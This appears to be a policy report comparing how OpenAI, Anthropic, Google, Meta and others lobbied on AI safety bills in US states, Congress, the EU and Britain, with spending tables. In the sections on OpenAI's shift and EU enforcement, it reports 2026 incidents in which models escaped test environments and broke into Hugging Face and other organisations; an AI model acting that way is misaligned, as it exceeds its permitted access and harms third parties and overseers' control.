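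Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such costs could form a "moat" that protects established companies from smaller ones. He accepted that the rules might also be necessary. A year earlier, OpenAI had argued for less regulation on similar grounds, writing that "early-stage teams often cannot" absorb compliance costs. SB 53 weakens both arguments because its heavier duties already don't apply to smaller developers. The costs would protect established companies only if California lowered its revenue threshold or customers came to expect the same safeguards from every developer.

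### The four California bills

On 9 September 2026, OpenAI endorsed four more California bills. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, wrote that the legislature had already passed all four and that they were on their way to the governor. The following is this report's own coding of whom they would bind.

| Bill | What it would do | Target |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Set up a process for designating organisations qualified to assess AI risks | Government |
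| AB 1405 | Make AI auditors register and meet standards of independence and transparency | Others only |
| SB 1119 | Require age checks, risk assessments, independent audits and parental controls for companion chatbots used by children and teenagers | Author and peers |
| AB 1864 | Make gene-synthesis companies and makers of synthesis equipment follow federal screening standards | Others only |

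Only SB 1119 would put direct duties on OpenAI. The calculation excludes duties on government, so the self-binding rate for the four endorsements is 1 out of 3. OpenAI (2026) wrote to Newsom on 28 August in support of SB 1119, saying the bill built on youth safety measures the company had long supported and advanced through its products. The bill's independent audits would probably still be new. The other three bills could later make oversight of OpenAI work better, especially if another law required outside assessments, which none of the three does.

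The timing of OpenAI's support also matters, because it endorsed these bills when it could no longer bargain over their text. Support at that stage still has some value, since a governor can veto a bill, as Newsom did with SB 1047. But it shows less willingness to accept a burden than support for a bill whose outcome is still undecided. OpenAI's endorsement of the Illinois audits came earlier and is better evidence of that willingness. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53, days before the legislature's final vote, is also better evidence.

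Lehane also listed SB 53 among the laws that OpenAI "has supported". OpenAI did support it in 2026, but Lehane's statement omits that the company lobbied against the bill in 2025.

### Why OpenAI changed

Lehane said OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of these bills but reconsidered because of a recent jump in AI capabilities. He cited the abilities of Astra, OpenAI's new model, and early evidence that AI was speeding up AI research. He wrote that voluntary commitments were no longer enough.

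The July attack on Hugging Face is an obvious alternative explanation, since OpenAI had good reasons to look responsible after its models broke into another company. The attack can't explain the whole change, because OpenAI had already endorsed audits in May and published its plan for federal duties in June. It may well explain why OpenAI went further in August.

There was also a political reason. Politico summarised Lehane's strategy as co-opting the "patchwork" of state laws that OpenAI had failed to defeat. In May 2026, Hashim argued in *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* that each new state requirement strengthened safety advocates' bargaining position in Washington, so opponents of regulation had probably already missed their best deal. A company that believed this would want to settle on moderate rules quickly.

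Lehane's writing supports a mixture of these explanations. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, published on 15 July, Lehane (2026) told states to keep to three core elements: safety frameworks with published risk assessments, incident reporting and independent audits. He wrote that anything more risked "policy creep". Eight weeks later he wrote that "harmonization does not mean freezing requirements in place". The political strategy was the same in both posts, but OpenAI had become more willing to let states add to the rules.

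### Massachusetts

Anthropic and OpenAI differ more clearly over a provision in a Massachusetts bill than over any other bill. According to *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026), the provision would require leading developers to undergo independent reviews of their models' catastrophic risks at least every 120 days. The findings would be public, but the state could not use them to halt AI development. A separate yearly review would check compliance, much as in Illinois.

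Anthropic supported the state AI safety bill while its text could still change, and called it "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". The bill would require more of Anthropic than the company's own federal framework, which asks for a risk report and an outside review about every six months. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported that Google and OpenAI opposed it.

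OpenAI argued that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people from the risks lawmakers feared. The state would have no power to stop a release, so any delay would have to come from the review itself. The review could cause delay, because evaluators need time with staff and models, but the objection is weaker than it would be against a licensing system.

Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of state policy, told Ryan that the Illinois audit resembled a yearly car inspection and that Massachusetts wanted to take the engine apart and rebuild it. The comparison makes the Illinois audit sound stricter than it is, because a car inspector applies the state's standards, while the Illinois audit applies standards that the developer wrote.

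OpenAI's June plan proposed regular technical assessments by federally certified outside organisations, so the company does not reject such evaluations in principle. Lehane wrote in July that states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts with access to classified systems, but under the Massachusetts provision outside organisations would do the evaluating, not state officials. OpenAI thus objected to the duty in a bill that could pass while supporting it in a federal system that did not yet exist. Lehane's September statement that OpenAI supported "independent audits" in the Massachusetts legislation is consistent with that objection, since the bill contains both an audit and the more demanding evaluations.

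The provision might never take effect. In *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, Mendelsohn (2026) explained in December that the Senate had put the provision in an economic development bill, but the House had passed its version of the bill without it, by 148 votes to 2. The bill will lapse unless negotiators from the two chambers agree by 5 January 2027.

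### What trade associations said

Google and Meta have no entry for New York's RAISE Act in the table, although groups connected to them opposed it. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Meta, and Tech:NYC, which Meta co-founded, urged Governor Kathy Hochul to veto the bill. Both groups also have ties to Google. A third group, the AI Alliance, wrote to state leaders objecting to the bill's scope.

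The institute treats this as Meta opposing the bill "through multiple affiliated groups". The table leaves out association letters, as the coding method requires, so Google and Meta have blank entries and look neutral when they probably weren't.

Anthropic criticised the same bill under its own name. Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* reported that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark found some definitions too broad or unclear and saw "a real risk to smaller companies". The version he criticised barred companies from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Clark commented before the negotiations that produced the final law, so his comments do not show opposition to the act now in force.

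### The federal bills

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Industry, civil society and labour groups opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). OpenAI's Lehane called the draft productive and many of its provisions "worthy of support", which left the company free to oppose any particular one.

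The FRONTIER Act followed on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that the bill would set uniform national standards for transparency, independent audits, incident reporting and risk assessment, with duties that vary by the size of the developer. In September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, Lehane told lawmakers that OpenAI supported parts of the bill, including the audits. CBS called this the company's first support for a federal audit mandate. OpenAI had already proposed one in its June plan, but now it was backing a requirement in an actual bill. OpenAI also stood to benefit from the bill, which offered the national uniformity it wanted.

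In December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three proposals: a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. MONITOR would require approval before release. SAFE would place government evaluators inside companies, limit how fast capabilities could grow and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against others.

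OpenAI could not support any of the three as written without abandoning its June position that CAISI should not approve or block releases, and it would not get preemption in return. The SAFE draft is closer to Amodei's proposals because it includes embedded evaluators and control over the pace of AI research, although its evaluators would come from the government. Both companies have made general promises that do not amount to positions on a bill. Lehane expected to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", and Amodei said on 7 December that Anthropic would support bills that fitted his principles or seek changes to them.

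Hashim and colleagues also reported that a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. A company that endorses audits in 2027 will therefore be offering much less than OpenAI did in May 2026.

### The moratorium fight of 2025

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to freeze state regulation of AI for ten years without proposing a federal safety rule in exchange. This was the clearest case of preemption that offered frontier developers only relief from regulation.

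Anthropic opposed the freeze, and Amodei argued against it in a *New York Times* essay on 5 June 2025. He noted that the leading developers published their safety policies without any obligation to do so, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that the company's lobbying against the measure had annoyed the White House. Anthropic's opposition is some of the best evidence that it was willing to accept constraint, because the freeze would have benefited the company and opposing it hurt it politically. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze in July.

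The Future of Life Institute lists Google, Meta and OpenAI as supporters of preemption that year. Most of its evidence comes from the companies' March submissions to the White House, written before the moratorium fight. Those submissions show that the companies wanted one national framework, but not that they wanted to bar states from regulating AI for ten years without one.

The idea of overriding state AI laws returned within months. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) traces it from Donald Trump's demand in November 2025 for "one Federal Standard", through the December executive order, to the Great American AI Act. That draft bill would override state laws on AI development for three years and impose federal duties on developers. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that its wording could override the California, New York and Illinois laws.

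### Two routes to a national rule

Under OpenAI's "reverse federalism", the company accepts real duties in each state until Congress adopts the states' common rules. It seeks to limit those duties by asking other states to leave out some requirements. A legislature that follows Lehane's July advice would copy the Illinois law without adding evaluations like those in Massachusetts.

OpenAI's plan would have federal law override state law once Congress acts. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the plan specifies preemption far more fully than the tests and institutions it depends on. Congress could enact the preemption clause immediately, but the assessments that would justify it might take years to set up.

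Anthropic supports federal law overriding state safety rules only if the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework. In an October 2026 statement quoted by Mowshowitz, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said it had insisted since 2024 on "a very strong federal standard". He wanted any preemption of state law to be narrow, "even scalpel-like", and compared it to federal rules on nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices.

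Anthropic's leaked draft bill did not meet that condition. According to Stanciuc, it would have overridden state laws on public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting, while leaving child-safety and civil-rights laws alone. Hashim found its treatment of the existing frontier laws mostly similar to the FRONTIER Act's. Mowshowitz replied to Cimino that the draft was not a very strong federal standard, and Cimino conceded that the wording needed to change. In his December post, Amodei said federal rules should serve mainly as a floor that states may exceed. A floor gives a developer almost no relief from state laws, so if Anthropic keeps to that position, it will have largely dropped the request for relief in its October draft.

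Google and Meta have said less about what they would accept in exchange for a federal override of state law. In 2025, Google argued that differing state rules could hinder innovation, and Meta argued that they would make compliance harder. Neither company tied its request to a federal safety duty of a particular strength.

### How a binding federal rule can reduce constraint

If Congress enacted the 15-day incident reporting deadline in Anthropic's June framework and overrode state reporting laws, developers would have more time to report than the 72 hours New York and Illinois allow. Cimino said a common federal standard makes sense for incident reporting.

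Counting one self-binding proposal and one relief request gives a self-binding rate of 50%. But a developer that operates in New York would have 12 more days to report. It would gain no new duty, because California already requires a report within 15 days. Its total burden would fall, so the strict rate would be zero.

The effect is harder to judge when a federal law is stricter than state law in one respect and looser in another. Anthropic's draft would have required an outside evaluation every 180 days, which no state law yet requires. It would also have blocked Massachusetts from requiring one every 120 days, and stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risks. Developers would probably have faced more scrutiny when the draft became law, but two years later they might have faced less than they would have without it, because only Congress could have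 tightened these rules. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing non-profit, told Hashim that a law which overrides state safety rules should at least create a federal system that can evolve.

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier safety that anyone had proposed. He still thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so much state law, a problem that a simple count of the bill's duties would not show. He wanted Congress to fix the bill rather than abandon it.

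### The case for a single rule

Lehane is right that few states could assemble the classified knowledge and specialised staff needed to test whether a model can help design a biological weapon, and this is the companies' best argument. He also argues that a consistent process would get defensive tools to hospitals, power companies and allies sooner, and that the United States can't lead on international standards while its own rules differ from state to state. Fifty separate testing regimes would waste effort that developers could put into safety.

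But this is a stronger argument for federal testing than for a ban on state rules. A state doesn't need access to classified systems to require a company to hire evaluators, publish their findings and report accidents. The existing state laws also aren't much of a patchwork, since New York and Illinois copied California's definitions and both allow for a sufficiently strict federal standard.

The argument about start-ups is even weaker. Lehane wrote in July that inconsistent state laws drain resources, particularly at small companies. In September he wrote that frontier safety requirements should apply only to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" building the most capable systems. If legislators follow that advice, as the three states largely have, inconsistent laws mainly burden OpenAI and its largest competitors.

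## Positions on European and British rules

In 2022 and 2023, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta all asked the EU to lighten the duties that its AI Act would place on them. By mid-2023, OpenAI and Microsoft were also calling for the United States to require licences for powerful models. Once the Act was law, every company in this comparison except Meta signed at least part of a code that explains how to comply with it. Anthropic's European record does not conflict with its American one, but it is short. The Future of Life Institute found no public position from Anthropic on the Act itself.

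### OpenAI's 2022 paper

The European Commission's first draft of the Act, from 2021, regulated AI by its use. It banned some uses and set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, in fields such as employment and education. General-purpose models fit badly into this scheme because they have no fixed use. Lawmakers therefore argued over whether to treat them all as high-risk, which would have required their developers to follow rules on transparency, traceability and human oversight.

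OpenAI sent officials a seven-page paper on the subject in September 2022. It became public only when Perrigo (2023) obtained it through a freedom of information request and reported on it in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. The paper contains four main requests.

| What OpenAI wanted to change | What it suggested instead |
|---|---|
| Wording that might make all its general-purpose systems high-risk | An exemption for developers that rule out high-risk uses in their instructions, regularly assess possible misuse and take reasonable steps against it |
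| An amendment making systems high-risk if their text could pass as human | Reliance on the Act's separate labelling rules, with measures such as watermarks |
| A new conformity assessment after each substantial change to a system | No new assessment for safety improvements, unless the developer had reason to think a change was harmful |
| High-risk status for a wide range of uses in education and employment | Exceptions for tasks such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions |

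All four are requests for relief. In the first two, OpenAI was also willing to accept some duties, but these would have changed little because, by its own account, it already reviewed misuse and could verify which images its software had made.

OpenAI had a good argument for the first request. The draft denied the exemption to any developer with "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused", so a developer could have kept its exemption by not looking for misuse. OpenAI was right that this would discourage safety work. But under OpenAI's replacement, a developer that did look for misuse would have been exempt from all the high-risk rules. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now summed up the paper for Perrigo as "trust us to self-regulate".

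The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment on human-like text and did not treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk. It instead created a category of "foundation models" with a shorter list of duties, including risk assessments. OpenAI said it had supported this category, which counts as a self-binding position. But in May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He soon withdrew the warning.

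That same month, Altman asked the US Senate for an agency that could grant and revoke licences for the most powerful AI systems. The American licences were still only an idea, while the European duties were in a draft law about to enter final negotiations.

The Future of Life Institute also reports that OpenAI tried to delay the Act's transparency requirements and to limit liability. Perrigo, whom the institute cites, describes neither attempt.

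### Duties for those who use the models

Google argued that the Act should regulate uses, not models. In a document it sent to EU commissioners' offices in summer 2022, it called general-purpose systems "purpose neutral" and said they "are not themselves high-risk". Perrigo (2023), in *Big Tech Is Already Lobbying to Water Down Europe's AI Rules*, reports that Microsoft made similar arguments through industry groups. One of them, The Software Alliance, wanted the duties "assigned to the user" who uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose.

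Under the coding used here, this argument counts as two proposals. Removing the duty from the developer is a relief request, and placing it on the business that deploys the model is an other-binding proposal. If a recruitment firm used Google's model to build a tool for ranking job applicants, the firm, not Google, would have to show that the tool was safe. The rule could still apply to Google when it sold its own high-risk product, but not when it only supplied the model.

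The argument has some merit, because a developer can't foresee everything its customers will build, and a recruitment firm knows more about how it chooses staff. But only the developer knows how it trained the model and is able to retrain it. The firms that would take on the duty are also often much smaller than the developer. *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담* (송, 2026), a Korean news article, gives an estimate of €29,300 a year in compliance costs for each system. That would be a much heavier burden for a start-up with several products than for Google.

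Google made much the same argument to the White House in 2025, when it said that developers should not be responsible for their customers' misuse.

According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta's main request was that the EU AI Act exclude open-source models from the high-risk category. This would have relieved Meta of a duty without placing it on anyone else. Meta also sent EU governments a 134-page document with its own wording for dozens of articles.

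### The final negotiations

Microsoft's position in Europe is the hardest to reconcile with what it said at home. Its 2023 blueprint for the United States would have required internal and external experts to test highly capable models before release. That same year, Microsoft proposed that EU governments remove "references to independent experts" from the rules for foundation models and exempt models not on the market. The source is *Byte by byte* (2023), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence and obtained the companies' papers through freedom of information requests.

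In October 2023, negotiators of the EU AI Act considered adding a top tier for the most capable models, with regular checks by independent auditors. Microsoft wrote that the Act should focus "only on the most capable category of models", which was closer to its American plan. Google wanted negotiators to reject the tier and compared the approach to regulating the details of how a car is made instead of crash-testing it.

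Google, Microsoft and Meta also opposed making developers disclose the copyrighted material in their training data. Microsoft called the requirement "disproportionate and burdensome".

Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI involving senior Commission officials in 2023, 84 with industry and 12 with civil society. These figures measure how much access companies had but not how much influence. In November 2023, the group concluded that big technology companies had "largely succeeded" in keeping out much-needed requirements for foundation models. Negotiations were still under way, however, and the final Act did include duties for developers of such models. Where the companies did succeed, they had help from France, Germany and Italy, which reportedly opposed any regulation of foundation models that autumn.

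### Who signed the Code of Practice

The EU published its Code of Practice for general-purpose models on 10 July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to all developers of these models, and its safety and security chapter applies to developers of the most advanced ones.

| Company | Decision | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Signed all three chapters | – |
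| xAI | Signed only the safety and security chapter | Supports AI safety, but considers the other chapters harmful |
| Meta | Refused | Legal uncertainty, and measures that go beyond the Act |

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists the signatories, and Outlook Business (2025) gives xAI's reason. Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025) quotes Meta's reasons from a statement by Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, who wrote that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI."

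Signing the Code counts as a voluntary self-binding commitment, but it is unclear how much burden it adds. The Act applies to Meta as well, and companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply. The European Commission even advertises the Code as a way to reduce paperwork.

However, the Code is more specific than the Act, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59* (2025) explains, so a company that signs has less room to argue later that a lighter method would satisfy the law. Meta, which did not sign, has more room to make that argument.

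Meta's objection to the Code can't have been only about copyright or transparency. MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025) notes that the Commission had already said companies could opt out of individual chapters. Meta could have signed the safety chapter alone, as xAI did two weeks later.

The copyright chapter shows why signing a code is weaker evidence of what a company wants than proposing a rule. In March 2025, OpenAI complained to the White House about European rules that let owners keep their work out of training data. A few months later it agreed to sign a code whose copyright chapter helps developers comply with EU copyright law. None of the five full signatories has proposed a copyright rule at home that would bind itself. They accepted the chapter in a market where the law already required them to have a copyright policy.

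### Delay and enforcement

In June 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act. According to 송, the requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems will apply from December 2027, and those for high-risk AI built into regulated products from August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argued that the changes were mostly cosmetic and only gave the EU more time.

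Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, reported that industry found the EU's wider deregulation drive too slow, while digital rights groups thought it went too far. The complaint came from industry in general, so the coding does not attribute it to any frontier developer. The delay matters less to frontier companies as model developers than to businesses that sell high-risk systems, because the duties for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025.

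The Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about incidents that summer in which their models escaped test environments and hacked other organisations. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's attacked three organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, the EU's AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

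OpenAI and Anthropic had replied to the European Commission, and formal investigations could follow in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Neither company immediately answered Bloomberg's request for comment.

The legal dispute is about the Act's exemption for research. Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers the incidents, because they happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

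If OpenAI relied on the exemption, it would be asking Europe for relief over the kind of incident that it asked California in August 2026 to regulate. Relying on it would be less awkward for Anthropic, whose June framework covers internal models only if they are substantially riskier than the ones customers can use.

### Britain

Britain has relied on voluntary testing. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind continued to share their models with British and American testing bodies, though no regulation required it. Hersey saw the wider pattern as an attempt to avoid strict rules in both countries. That interpretation would match OpenAI's position in the United States at the time, but it fits Anthropic less well, since Anthropic had just endorsed California's SB 53.

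OpenAI told a House of Lords committee in December 2023 that training leading models without copyrighted material would be impossible. It later made a similar argument for fair use to the White House.

On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

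- Humans can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

OpenAI and Anthropic have already proposed American rules on the second and third of these, so they could endorse the compact at this level of detail without offering anything new. Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind before the announcement and planned to speak to Altman. The announcement describes what Burnham asked them but not their answers.

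Britain also has no detailed rule yet for the companies to accept or reject. In October, Breese (2026) wrote in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should address.

### One duty on both sides of the Atlantic

The next table compares the companies' positions on outside evaluation, in which someone other than the developer tests its models or checks its safety work. It omits Amazon, whose American submission took no clear position on this.

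| Company | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed it in SB 1047 (2024); proposed yearly audits and CAISI evaluations (2026) | Wanted an exemption based on developers' own misuse assessments (2022); signed the safety chapter (2025) |
| Anthropic | Proposed mandatory independent evaluators (2026) | Signed the safety chapter (2025) |
| Google | Supported voluntary testing (2025); opposed the Massachusetts evaluations (2026) | Opposed the top tier, with its independent audits (2023); signed the safety chapter (2025) |
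| Microsoft | Proposed tests by external experts as part of licensing (2023) | Wanted references to independent experts removed (2023); signed the safety chapter (2025) |
| Meta | Rejects review before release (2026) | Refused to sign the Code (2025) |
| xAI | Agreed to voluntary testing by CAISI (2026) | Signed the safety chapter (2025) |

The companies could often fairly reply that they can oppose European rules and still support American ones, because the European rules are broader and more detailed. The American state laws cover a few kinds of catastrophe, while the Parliament's 2023 draft also covered risks to fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. A company could reasonably want outside experts to check whether its model helps build biological weapons, but not want to prove that the model is harmless to democracy. The difference in breadth also explains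 why xAI signed only one chapter of the Code.

The breadth of the Parliament's draft explains Microsoft's request less well. If breadth was the problem, Microsoft could have asked to limit the independent experts' role to the most capable models and the gravest dangers, but it asked to remove the references to the experts. Breadth also does little to explain Google's opposition to the top tier, which one research group estimated would cover only about ten developers. But Google had not proposed mandatory outside audits in the United States either, so its positions were consistent.

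Most of the European requests from 2022 and 2023 come from papers that the companies gave to officials privately, while most of the American positions come from documents that the companies published. Some of the apparent gap between the continents may therefore reflect a difference between what companies say in private and in public. Anthropic's leaked American draft bill also suggests this, because it was more lenient toward developers than the company's published framework.

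## What lobbying reports and political spending show

Lobbying reports alone don't show whether a company supported rules that would bind itself, because companies don't have to say on the form which side they took. Political donations are easier to interpret, because the groups that receive them state their goals publicly. But many of the largest donations come from executives and investors, whose views may differ from their company's. For example, OpenAI now supports mandatory audits, but its president helped fund a network that campaigned against an author of New York's frontier AI law.

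### What a lobbying report contains

Federal law requires companies that employ lobbyists, and firms that lobby for clients, to file form LD-2 every quarter.

| Field | What the filer enters |
|---|---|
| Filer and client | Who did the lobbying, and for whom |
| Amount | One total for the quarter, rounded to the nearest $10,000, with no split by subject |
| Issue codes | Three-letter codes from a fixed list, such as CPT for copyright, patents and trademarks |
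| Specific issues | A free description under each code, often with bill names or numbers |
| Bodies contacted | The House, the Senate and any federal agencies, listed for each code |
| Lobbyists | Their names, and any senior government jobs that new ones recently held |
| Foreign interests | Any foreign organisation with a stake in the issue |

Anthropic's lobbying report for the second quarter of 2025 lists the issues the company lobbied on but not the positions it took. According to Axios (2025), the company spent $910,000 and lobbied on the AI provisions in the reconciliation bill, competition between the United States and China, and export controls. The reconciliation bill, a budget bill, contained the ten-year freeze on state AI laws. Anthropic wanted Congress to remove the freeze, but a company that wanted to keep it could have made the same entry.

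The lobbying firm Aquia Group has also worked for Anthropic, and congress.wiki records $240,000 across four of the firm's filings. The filings name the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would require chip makers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before exporting them to countries such as China. Naming the bill doesn't show that Anthropic supported it, because a chip maker lobbying against it would have named it in the same way.

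Adding Aquia's fees to Anthropic's own total would count the same money twice, because a company's report already includes what it pays outside firms. The federal form has no field for contacts with state officials, so it would not show OpenAI's lobbying against California's SB 53 in 2025, although that lobbying is some of the best evidence of what the company wanted at the time.

### Working out which side a company took

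A coder has to find the company's position in other documents. This rule keeps the guesswork visible:

1. Record "for" or "against" if the company took a position on the bill in its own name, or a news report describes what its lobbyists asked for, in the same quarter or the one before or after.
2. Record "probably for" or "probably against" if the company took a position on the same kind of requirement elsewhere within the past year.
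3. Otherwise, record "unknown".

Anthropic's entry on the reconciliation bill becomes "against", because Transformer reported at the time that the company was lobbying against the freeze. Its entry on the GAIN AI Act becomes "probably for", because Anthropic asked the White House for tighter chip controls in March 2025. That bill would bind chip makers and their customers, so the entry counts as support for a rule that would bind others. An entry that gives only a subject, such as "AI and copyright", stays "unknown" because it doesn't identify a bill.

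The rule probably makes companies look more willing to be bound than they are. Henshall (2024) reported in TIME that many AI companies were publicly open to regulation but tended to argue for permissive or voluntary rules in closed-door meetings. Companies are also more likely to publish the positions they are proud of, so relief requests may be overrepresented among the "unknown" entries.

A company can also support a bill while lobbying to soften it, as Anthropic did with SB 1047. Listing the company as "for" the bill would then be accurate but would give a misleading picture of its lobbying. A bill can also change so much between quarters that an old statement about it no longer applies.

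### How much the companies spend

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. That was 23% more than in the previous quarter and 61% more than a year earlier. The three have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

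Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same quarter (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026), barely more than the $5.8 million it spent a year earlier (Axios, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*, 2025).

The table's 2025 totals come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, the half-year totals from PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC*, and the quarterly totals from Axios's *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). A dash means the source for that column gives no figure.

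| Company | 2025 | First half of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.29 million | – | $5.99 million |
| Amazon | $17.89 million | – | – |
| Google (Alphabet) | $13.10 million | – | $3.57 million |
| Microsoft | $9.36 million | – | $2.69 million |
| Anthropic | – | $3.53 million | – |
| OpenAI | – | $2.22 million | $1.2 million |

Anthropic and OpenAI each spent about $1.2 million in the first half of 2025, so Anthropic's lobbying spending nearly tripled in a year while OpenAI's nearly doubled. Anthropic's increase shouldn't all be credited to its support for regulation, because the subjects it reported for early 2026 included its dispute with the Pentagon, energy infrastructure and permits, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). OpenAI reported copyright, cybersecurity, cloud computing and infrastructure.

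The totals for the larger companies are even harder to connect to AI. In the same quarter, Microsoft's lobbying subjects included tax, digital trade and software patents, and Meta's included encryption and cross-border data flows. Since companies report only one amount on form LD-2, nobody outside these companies can tell how much they spent on lobbying about frontier models.

Not all the lobbying is about regulation. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the Financial Times that the companies were arguing for government support as much as they were deterring regulation. This report codes the first as "government" proposals and the second as relief requests, but a single LD-2 total can cover both.

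Counts of everyone who lobbies on AI are even less useful here. Moore (2026), in *AI Boom on K Street*, cites a finding by the campaign group Public Citizen that more than one in four federal lobbyists worked on AI in 2025. Some of them were working against the developers. For example, the Recording Industry Association of America, whose members object to the use of their music for training, paid lobbyists more than $1 million that year, according to Bloomberg Government.

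### The bills named in 2024

Using data from OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in politics, Dinesh counted 401 bills and resolutions that eight companies named in their 2024 lobbying reports. Of these, 84 had artificial intelligence, algorithms or deepfakes in the title.

| Company | Bills named | About AI | Share about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 126 | 30 | 24% |
| Amazon | 108 | 7 | 6% |
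| Google | 103 | 22 | 21% |
| Meta | 43 | 11 | 26% |
| OpenAI | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Palantir | 7 | 0 | 0% |
| Anthropic | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Nvidia | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Total | 401 | 84 | 21% |

The totals add up the companies' separate lists, so a bill that Google and Microsoft both named counts twice. The search by title also misses important bills whose titles don't mention AI, such as the 2025 budget bill, which came closer than any other to wiping out state AI laws.

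The table shows that AI legislation was all that OpenAI and Anthropic lobbied Congress about in 2024, while it made up about a quarter or less of the bills that Google, Meta and Microsoft each lobbied on. Microsoft lobbied on the most AI bills, 30, but the data don't show which of them it supported. Dinesh writes that Microsoft "lobbied for" these bills, but it may have opposed some of them.

### Trade associations

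A trade association files lobbying reports under its own name, with one amount for all its members. Readers can't tell which member asked for what, or whether any member disagreed. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) combines the spending of 11 technology companies and their associations, for a total of $20 million in the first quarter of 2026. That total is a better measure of the industry's overall effort, but it doesn't help in comparing one company with another.

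The count of proposals excludes letters from trade associations, so it probably misses some requests by Google and Meta for relief from regulation, as with New York's RAISE Act. A company can publicly object to its association's letter, so its silence is weak evidence that it agrees.

### Who pays for the two election networks

A super PAC is a political action committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It must name its donors, but many super PACs have an affiliated 501(c)(4), a type of non-profit that can campaign on issues and give money to the super PAC without naming its own donors.

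Two such networks fought over AI regulation in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future began in August 2025, backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other investors. Public First formed a few months later to oppose it.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Rules it favours | Light regulation, and one federal framework that overrides stronger state rules | Stronger safeguards on AI |
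| Largest known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, at least $12.5 million each | Anthropic, at least $20 million, to the non-profit; Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, $1 million, to a super PAC |
| Raised, by its own account | More than $140 million by April 2026 | More than $80 million by June 2026 |
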